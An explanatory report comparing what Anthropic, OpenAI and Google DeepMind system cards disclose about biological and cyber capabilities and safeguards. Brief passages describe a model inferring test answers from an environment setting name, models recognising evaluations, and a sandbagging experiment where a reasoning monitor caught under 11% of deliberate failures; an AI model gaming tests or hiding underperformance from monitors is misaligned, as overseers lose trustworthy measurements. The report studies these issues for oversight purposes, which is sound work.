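# What frontier system cards disclose about dangerous capabilities and about safeguards

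## System cards, capability thresholds and safeguards

A system card is the public report that an AI developer issues with a new model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for, and which safeguards the developer put in place before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such reports, in different formats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with stricter and looser safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages and has chapters on subjects ranging from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page that OpenAI published on 3 September and revised or extended on three later dates that month. Google DeepMind publishes *Model cards*, which it describes as "simple, structured overviews" of how it designed and evaluated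 a model, and puts the full results in separate safety reports. Here, the term "system card" covers both kinds of Google document.

Each system card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which capabilities require which protections. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

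The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows how such a policy works. The company identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need for each. It tests new models against those levels using "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds meant to give notice before a model reaches a dangerous level between full assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response, which usually means adding safeguards. The company then estimates the remaining risk, and an internal governance body decides whether it is acceptable. The developer reports the outcome for one model in a system card. The developer both writes the policy and decides whether its model has satisfied it, although laws in California and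 the European Union now impose some reporting duties.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Each developer has its own names for these levels. The table lists the names for chemical and biological weapons, which all three frameworks cover. Google DeepMind groups these weapons with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

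| Developer | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | The model can stand in for the scarce experts whom novel weapons of this kind require |
| Anthropic, earlier | AI Safety Levels 2 and 3 (ASL-2, ASL-3) | Sets of protections: a baseline, and a stricter standard aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers |
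| OpenAI | High | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN Critical Capability Level | The model gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm at a severe scale |
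| Google DeepMind | CBRN Tracked Capability Level | The same, where the harm could be significant but not severe |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, since both concern weapons that already exist and people without expertise. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern new weapons. Google DeepMind defines its levels by the scale of the harm and the attacker's resources, so they have no exact counterpart at the other two companies. The word "critical" is easy to misread because OpenAI uses it for its top tier, while Google DeepMind calls every main threshold a Critical Capability Level.

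The AI Safety Levels refer to protections rather than abilities. Under the older version of Anthropic's policy, a model had to have the next level of protection if it reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic could not show that it was sufficiently far below one. The September 2026 card uses the CB labels for chemical and biological risk.

None of these definitions contains a number. The developer has to judge when a model has crossed a line described in phrases like "meaningful assistance" and "severe scale", and test scores inform that judgement without settling it. The frameworks also set thresholds for other dangers, including cyberattacks in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. In a post before Astra's release, OpenAI said a model reaches its Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help,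 or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm the model could do. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers that flag or block harmful exchanges. A classifier can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal state. Developers monitor use over longer periods and ban accounts. They may reserve the riskier abilities for users they have vetted, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes. Some pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block, and then fix the weaknesses they find. Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because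 anyone who steals them can run a copy without the classifiers and train it further to remove the refusals. Most of these measures address misuse by people, but OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for harm that no user asked for.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

Stein-Perlman, of the blog AI Lab Watch, wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that a developer can show either that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the model is safe even if it has them.

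A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks dangerous capabilities. To cause a certain kind of catastrophe with a model's help, an attacker would need a model of at least a certain ability. If tests place the model below that level, the argument goes, releasing it adds little to the danger, however weak its safeguards are. This argument depends on capability findings, meaning the test results and the conclusions the developer draws from them. Google DeepMind has made it a rule that a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities that severe harm would require. The argument's weak point is the testing. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities that the testers missed.

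The argument that a model is capable of harm but safeguards prevent it needs more premises. The developer has to show that attackers can neither get dangerous help through the product nor steal the weights and run the model themselves. Google DeepMind turns these into two conditions for releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold. The product's safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the security around the weights must either meet a recommended standard or be adequate on some other ground. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the company also writes a safety case, a structured argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument now depends mainly on effectiveness claims, which state how well a safeguard prevents the harm it targets.

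The evidence an outsider needs depends on whether the developer argues that its model lacks dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a card reports that a model outscores most virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the first case, that result counts directly against the developer's argument. In the second, it shows only how much dangerous capability the safeguards have to block. A description of the safeguards isn't enough either, since a classifier can miss a great deal or run on only some products. Stein-Perlman raised the latter worry about the 2025 safeguards, judging that some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled but that it was unclear whether they were always on. If a developer publishes detailed capability findings but only asserts that its safeguards are sufficient, it has left out the evidence its argument depends on.

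When judging the remaining risk, Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. That reasoning may be sound for a single release, but it means a developer can find a model acceptable partly because other developers' safeguards are weak. Readers of a card would need to know how much the decision depended on that comparison.

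### The shift in 2025

Until the spring of 2025, developers relied on the argument from inability. According to Stein-Perlman, they said their models had no dangerous biological capabilities, but he thought their published tests did not support this. He made the same criticism of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, the last models for which the three companies made this argument before switching to the other one for their strongest systems.

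The change began with Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May, which is consistent with the date on Anthropic's report on the new protections, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. The system card for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same month, places Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

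OpenAI followed in July, by Stein-Perlman's dating, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, its first model to get that designation. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August. Google DeepMind took the step with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI said in August that Grok 4, released in July, also had dangerous capabilities that called for safeguards, making xAI the fourth developer to change its argument in about three months.

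Not all developers supplied the evidence needed to argue that safeguards made their models safe. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI, and Anthropic especially, had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind's report had almost nothing on the subject and did not specify that the company used classifiers to block harmful outputs. He found every company's claims about protecting model weights either doubtful or too modest for the risk. This is one critic's reading, and the cards have changed a good deal since, but it is a useful baseline because it shows that developers differed widely in their evidence from the time they began to rely on this argument.

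The developers also worded their claims more cautiously than "the model can do it." When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. It applied them because it could no longer rule out the need as confidently as it had for earlier models, and because it wanted practice running them before they became necessary. It kept open the option of removing them if further tests were reassuring. The change therefore came more from a decision to require evidence that the protections were unnecessary than from a discovery about the model.

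That uncertainty remains. In the summary of the September 2026 card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but it later calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence and says that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. It adds that if safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI likewise treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI first said that it could not rule out Critical capability, but by release it had concluded that Astra reached the threshold outright.

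Most large releases now use both arguments, citing safeguards for some levels of danger and the model's inability for others. Anthropic relies on safeguards at CB-1 and on the model's weaknesses at CB-2, where it points to poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. OpenAI relies on safeguards for Astra's cyber abilities and for High-level biology. It relies on inability for Critical-level biology and for AI self-improvement, where it found the model below its High threshold. Although Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, it kept, as a precaution, the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had applied to the previous model.

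### The companion documents

A system card no longer contains everything a developer discloses about a model. Several other kinds of document carry part of the evidence:

- Risk reports. Anthropic publishes these on their own schedule, and each covers all of its models at the time. The August 2026 report describes the position as of 15 July and treats safeguards in more depth than a system card does. The card records what a new model changes in that assessment.
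- Safeguards reports. OpenAI writes one internally, and the safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of it. Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025 was a public document devoted to safeguards.
- Framework reports. Google DeepMind uses these to set out how it applied its framework to a particular model. It published one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The latest, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate chapters for the assessment of misuse risks and for the testing of misuse safeguards.
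- Overviews and advance notices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the main points of the Astra card into a single page, and OpenAI had already written about the model's cyber abilities before the release.

A card may seem thin because the fuller account is in another document. Anthropic's card lists the protections it applies at CB-1, concludes that they make catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible", and refers readers to the risk report for the reasons. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report internal. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership used that report in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Outside readers have a summary, from which OpenAI removed details it considered unsuitable for disclosure, such as information that might help attackers.

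## What counts as detail, and how capability findings are reported

Comparing what developers disclose about capabilities and about safeguards requires separate measures of length and checkability, because a long passage may contain little that a reader can check. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports in one sentence that the model built working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. The same card has a longer account of the model's poor strategic judgement in biology. That account may be just as accurate and may matter more for the risk, but an outsider can't tell whether other testers would have reached the same view.

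### Five questions for a test result

The measure of checkability used here comes from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe it as a checklist for presenting evaluations more clearly. Its first version has 28 criteria and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. It leaves out red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

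Much of the checklist comes down to five questions about any reported score:

1. What did the developer test, and how does it relate to a real threat?
2. How many questions or tasks did the test contain?
3. Under what conditions did the model take the test? This covers the version of the model, the active safeguards, the tools and the number of attempts.
4. With what human score, other baseline or threshold did the developer compare the result?
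5. How uncertain is the result, given the number of runs and the spread between them?

Under STREAM, a developer should also publish a sample question, explain the grading and state which results would have led to a different conclusion. The five questions also work well for cyberattacks and safeguards, though both are outside the standard's stated scope. For example, if a developer reports that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, a reader still needs to know how many requests it was tested on and how hard anyone tried to disguise them.

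### One result in full

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to measure whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory work. The company believes that lacking this hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure they wrote three questions, each describing an error and the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI's description answers the first two questions well, although it illustrates the test with a type of error rather than a complete question and answer.

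Twelve experts with doctorates then took the test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", the level above which a result counts as a sign of High capability. Two or three people's scores determine the 80th percentile in a group of twelve, so a different twelve experts could have produced a noticeably different threshold. OpenAI's description doesn't cover how long the experts had or whether they could look things up.

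Astra scored 48.44% with refusals counted as failures, which may understate what the model knows. OpenAI also gives an upper bound of 63.46%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. The 15-point difference is about 23 of the 156 questions. Both scores are above the threshold, so the verdict doesn't depend on how OpenAI treats refusals.

OpenAI's text gives neither a margin of error for this score nor the number of runs, though there must have been several, since 48.44% of 156 is not a whole number. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be at most √(0.4844 × 0.5156 / 156), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about 41% to 56%, which is above the threshold. But each protocol supplies three questions, and a model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three. If it always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would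 have only 52 independent items. The standard error would then be about 7 points, and the interval, about 35% to 62%, would include the threshold. The real margin lies somewhere between these cases. Astra very probably beat the threshold, but the test is not precise enough to justify reporting the score to two decimal places.

Despite these gaps, the result is well reported, because a reader can see what OpenAI measured, dispute the threshold and recalculate the margin. OpenAI also warns that the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which it stops distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones.

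### How much space each subject gets

The table compares how much space each developer gives to dangerous capabilities and to safeguards. Astra's card is a web page without page numbers, so its row gives rough character counts for the chapter on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| System card | Biological and chemical capability | Cyber capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | pp. 17–33, about 16 pages | pp. 46–52, about 6 pages | Cyber: pp. 45–46 and 52–58, about 7 pages. Biology: mainly one paragraph on p. 15 |
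| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 26,000 characters | 15,000 characters | 31,000 characters for both subjects |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | pp. 21–32, 12 pages, including radiological and nuclear weapons | pp. 33–39, 7 pages | pp. 8–12 and 55–62, 13 pages |

The largest imbalance is in Anthropic's coverage of biology, with about 16 pages on what the model can do and little more than a paragraph on safeguards. In cybersecurity, the same card has slightly more on safeguards than on capabilities. In the Astra chapter, the ratio of capability text to safeguard text is roughly five to three by character count, or about four to three if the capability text excludes about 9,000 characters on AI self-improvement.

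Argon's layout can mislead someone who reads only the beginning. Google DeepMind describes its mitigations on pages 8 to 12 and starts its frontier evaluations on page 13, which makes the safeguards look like a short preface. The tests of those safeguards are on pages 55 to 62. The report's longest assessment of a single misuse risk covers harmful manipulation, rather than biology or hacking, and takes up 15 pages.

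Page counts also leave out material in other chapters and documents. OpenAI's jailbreak tests are in a separate chapter of the Astra card, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of mitigations. Its argument about misaligned models alone fills more than 60 pages, including an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of the models. Some of the counted pages contain little text. Charts for a single RNA-design task fill most of three pages in Anthropic's biology section. The Astra total also includes two biology tests that OpenAI is retiring.

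Anthropic kept the same arrangement in its November card for Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) walk-through of that card, places biological threats, cyber and safeguards under the same chapter numbers as in September.

### Biological findings

OpenAI presents its biology results mainly as scores against thresholds. For the High level, it ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and counts Astra as above the threshold on three. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 55.78% against a threshold of 31%. On 108 questions about errors in published protocols, it stayed below the threshold of 54% whether or not refusals counted as successes. OpenAI counts it as above the threshold on the third test, TroubleshootingBench. The fourth test has 60 multiple-choice questions, many of them about tacit knowledge, which scientists rarely write down. Astra scored 63.33% on it against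 a threshold of 80%, but 90% when refusals count as successes, so whether it is above the threshold depends on how OpenAI treats refusals.

When refusals count as successes, a model that refuses more gets a higher adjusted score even if its capabilities haven't improved. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in the reported scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted score works well as a cautious upper bound when the company is deciding whether to apply protections, but it is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

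Other testers handle refusals differently, so three similar percentages can come from three different methods. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluated Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its calculation. Anthropic takes several of its scores from a helpful-only model, which should seldom refuse.

For the Critical level, OpenAI needs evidence about novel biological design, and its three new tests use unpublished laboratory data so that the model can't have seen the answers in training. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of these or on an older fourth test. For example, when predicting how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and describes its approach as preliminary. It doesn't say whether it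 fixed the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores, so a reader can't rule out that the scores influenced them.

OpenAI discloses that, while reviewing a protein-binding evaluation, it found that some interim versions of Astra had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test environment. Astra scored zero on the evaluation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. OpenAI is retiring the evaluation.

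Anthropic gives more weight to expert judgement. It had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate the model's contribution from 0 to 4. A 3 means the model was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it supplied rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. Anthropic publishes the scoring rules and plots each rating, so readers can see this disagreement, but the panel is too small to establish how useful the model would be to an attacker.

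Another exercise tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The two teams with a plant pathologist scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a plant pathologist beat one of these two teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is their opinion and not a measured effect, since Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model.

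Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 even though the model passed at least one benchmark of "notable capability" in both of the automated tests relevant to novel weapons. In an RNA prediction and design task, it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants from the leading edge of the field. In the second test, on whether altered viral shells would assemble correctly, the model's own reasoning outperformed a simple use of a specialised protein model. Anthropic reasons that such skills are necessary but far from sufficient for designing a novel weapon. The model was also short of new ideas, showed poor judgement, and made errors that only an expert would catch.

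That reasoning is plausible, since predicting what a sequence will do is one step in a long project. But it means a high score on these tests alone could not have reversed the conclusion. The decision rests largely on weaknesses people saw when they used the model. Most of them used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version than in the released model. The company has seen similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 and considers the findings relevant, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

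Anthropic also gives two conflicting accounts of which version it tested. On page 15, it says it ran every evaluation in the chapter on the final version of Mythos 5.1. On page 17, it says it used several versions, and that some scores from red teaming, uplift trials and the CB-1 tests came from the earlier helpful-only version. The second account is more detailed and probably correct, so a reader who stopped at the summary would probably get the version wrong. The model version is among the most basic items on the STREAM checklist.

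Google DeepMind organises its biological assessment by the levels in its framework. It describes the threats, then gives five pages to the Critical Capability Level and one to the lower Tracked Capability Level, followed by further question sets and outside testing. Another section covers whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. The cyber and manipulation assessments have separate sections on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

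### The same tests with different rules

OpenAI and Anthropic share some tests, which should make their models easy to compare. The table shows three cases. Anthropic calls its virology test the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI doesn't use that name, but both companies' tests come from SecureBio and have the same expert average of 22.1%.

| Test | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
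| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals as successes. Threshold: 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | 58%. Benchmark: 22.1%, the experts' average |
| Assembly of altered viral shells | 0.528 with 5,000 labelled examples. Threshold: 0.600, not reached | Better than a simple use of a protein model, with no labelled examples. Benchmark reached |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a browser engine | 100%, combining five attempts at each flaw | On average 11.8 of 16 steps per attempt. Full exploits in 222 of 410 runs |

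On the virology test the two models appear to be about equal, and both are far above the experts. Anthropic recently updated its version of the test, and the change in set-up reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 led by 59% to 56% on the old version, while Mythos 5 leads by 59% to 55% on the new one. Anthropic reasonably doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, so a reader can learn very little from gaps of three or four points between models on this test.

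Anthropic and OpenAI both used viral-shell tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, but reported different results. Anthropic set a low threshold, requiring its model only to beat a simple application of the protein model ESM-2. OpenAI set its threshold at 0.600, and Astra missed it. Astra would easily have passed a threshold similar to Anthropic's, since OpenAI reports that a simple ESM-2 baseline scores 0.288 on its version of the test. The tasks also differ in that OpenAI gave its model labelled examples to learn from. Even so, Anthropic's "above the benchmark" and OpenAI's "below the threshold" mostly reflect the different thresholds the companies set.

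The widest apparent gap is on ExploitBench, where OpenAI reports a score of 100% and Anthropic reports full exploits in just over half of all runs. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds, while Anthropic counts every attempt. A model that succeeds about half the time would therefore score very well under OpenAI's rule. Both methods are valid, since OpenAI's shows what a persistent attacker could achieve and Anthropic's shows how reliable each attempt is.

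### Cyber findings

Cyber results are easier to verify than biological ones because an automatic check can confirm whether an attack ran the intended code. The cards therefore contain more direct demonstrations of cyber capabilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on software from 228 open-source projects, asking it to find flaws without clues and then work towards an attack that used them. It did no better than its predecessors at finding flaws, with some success in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. It was better at exploiting them, earning the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Reporting the two abilities separately is useful because finding flaws also helps defenders.

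Some of the grading is open to question. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities, uses a judge model to check whether each successful attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested is also the judge. People have compared the judge's verdicts with expert reviews, but a model that misidentifies the flaw it used may repeat the mistake when judging. Anthropic discloses this arrangement, so readers can decide how much to discount the result.

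OpenAI found a different problem with ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability but succeeded with another published one that it recalled. OpenAI warns that contamination, where the training data already contains relevant answers, may have inflated Astra's perfect score. It built a second version of the benchmark using only vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and reports that Astra still achieved much higher success rates than GPT-5.6 Sol.

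OpenAI drew on tests by its own experts, as well as benchmarks, when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, using up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

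This is the evidence closest to OpenAI's definition of Critical, and also the hardest to check. OpenAI withholds the product names and technical details because the flaws may remain unpatched. It describes two successful cases, while its definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular, an outside evaluator, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ, though the targets and the time allowed may account for it. If OpenAI misjudged the model here, it erred on the side of caution.

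Anthropic reached a milder conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which scored well on some of the same benchmarks. Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers, and the higher one requires fully autonomous operations with novel offensive capability. It places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but close to the higher one, and says it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". It gives no score that would mark the boundary. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 card, and again saw no sign of novel offensive ability. Readers can therefore see scores rise from card to card without learning how much higher the scores must go before the tier changes.

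### Do the results support the conclusions?

Reed and colleagues carried out the main systematic check of how well system cards report capabilities. They scored the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these cards, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed available.

For most of the tests, two of the three authors scored the report independently and then settled disagreements with the third. They also invited the companies to object. Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives to one another, so at most 23 can apply to any one test. Together, the three cards met 16 of those 23 at least partially, and 8 fully. The best-reported single tests for o3 and Opus 4 each met 11 criteria at least partially, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the cards contained a sample question, full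 details of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have overturned the conclusion. All three authors helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might score the cards differently.

Their case studies show how an omission can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test. It had used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

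In its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder test format than the one the model was given, so that comparison favors the model.

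That example supports Stein-Perlman's objection that the published tests didn't justify the company's claim that its model lacked the capability. A card can report accurate scores and still omit the comparison that would make a reader doubt the conclusion. His objection matters less now that developers rely on safeguards for their strongest models, but it still applies where a developer says a model falls short of a higher threshold.

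Some of the gaps from 2025 have narrowed. OpenAI now gives a numerical threshold for each of its biology tests, and Anthropic does so for its automated biology tests. For AI research, Anthropic has said it thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on a test built from real engineering problems at the company. But a single card may give thresholds for some tests and omit them for others. On AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra's score of 78.05% at debugging research experiments is below the High threshold, but doesn't say what that threshold is.

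Developers report margins of error just as unevenly. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests but none in its text on the biology scores. Anthropic gives them for its index of general ability, where Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both fall inside that interval, so the index can't show that Mythos 5.1 is better than either.

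A result reported with answers to all five questions may still be impossible to repeat. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models before the September pair. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. The reasons include internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets and settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', although Anthropic has stopped publishing some contamination details it used to give. The full analysis is *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card*, in Simula's *CAISS reports*.

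Simula's finding concerns headline results in general, but the obstacles it describes also affect tests of dangerous capabilities. Some of these obstacles are justified. If OpenAI published all 156 TroubleshootingBench questions, outsiders could repeat the test, but future models might learn the answers in training. Developers could avoid much of this problem by publishing one sample question and letting an independent group run the rest. SecureBio already does something close to this for OpenAI. It scored Astra at 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which falls between OpenAI's two figures for OpenAI's own virology questions.

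Safeguards also make capability claims harder to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a task, the model refused or outside evaluators had to switch to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, because it was not public. A position paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), proposes that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, set rules for such claims.

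A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits look for misaligned conduct rather than dangerous skills, but the lack of such an estimate would also weaken a capability test if a model performed below its ability.

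To test whether Astra could deliberately underperform, OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment provides no evidence that Astra would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch such underperformance if the model tried it. The problem is most serious for conclusions that depend on low scores, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology.

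## What the cards say about how safeguards are built

A developer that accepts its model could help someone build a weapon has to explain what happens when that person asks for help. The three developers' explanations are easiest to compare by following one request through each system. Suppose someone with an undergraduate science degree is trying to grow a dangerous virus, and one step keeps failing. They describe it to a chatbot as an ordinary laboratory problem and ask what went wrong. The request is hard to detect because an honest student might use nearly the same words.

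### Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025

In the ASL-3 report it published alongside Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained how it meant to stop such requests. It chose a narrow threat model, aiming to keep people from getting extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what they could manage without a language model. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has one can keep asking questions until the work is done. Anthropic did not try to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular requests, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

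The design had three parts. First, classifiers checked both the user's messages and the model's replies in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic had trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges to teach them to tell would-be attackers from students. Second, Anthropic looked for jailbreaks that had got past these classifiers. Its methods included classifiers that ran after the conversation, a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and partnerships for sharing threat intelligence. Third, when Anthropic found a new jailbreak, it planned to generate many similar ones and train a new classifier on them.

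Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. These included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are large, with the speed limited a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff would have more chance to notice.

Anthropic's announcement was much weaker on evidence than on design. Anthropic said that testing before launch suggested the classifiers could substantially reduce successful jailbreaks while using moderately more computing power, but it gave no figure for the reduction. It named only a few of the security controls, so an outsider could not judge the rest. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's disclosures that summer a reasonable outline but not a complete case, which seems fair. A reader could learn what each part was for and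 how the parts fitted together, but not how likely the virus question was to get through.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI takes a similar view of the attacker. In the Astra card, it expects people seeking a known pathogen to probe the model persistently for dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. It worries less about a single reply getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated help tailored to each problem. Its stated aim for the general product is therefore to create "meaningful friction" through refusals, blocks and bans.

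This aim is more modest than preventing every harmful answer, and it depends on the hypothesis being right. The hypothesis probably holds for someone asking about one failed step at a time. It becomes less reliable as models get better at long tasks, because one session can then include much of the troubleshooting that used to take many sessions.

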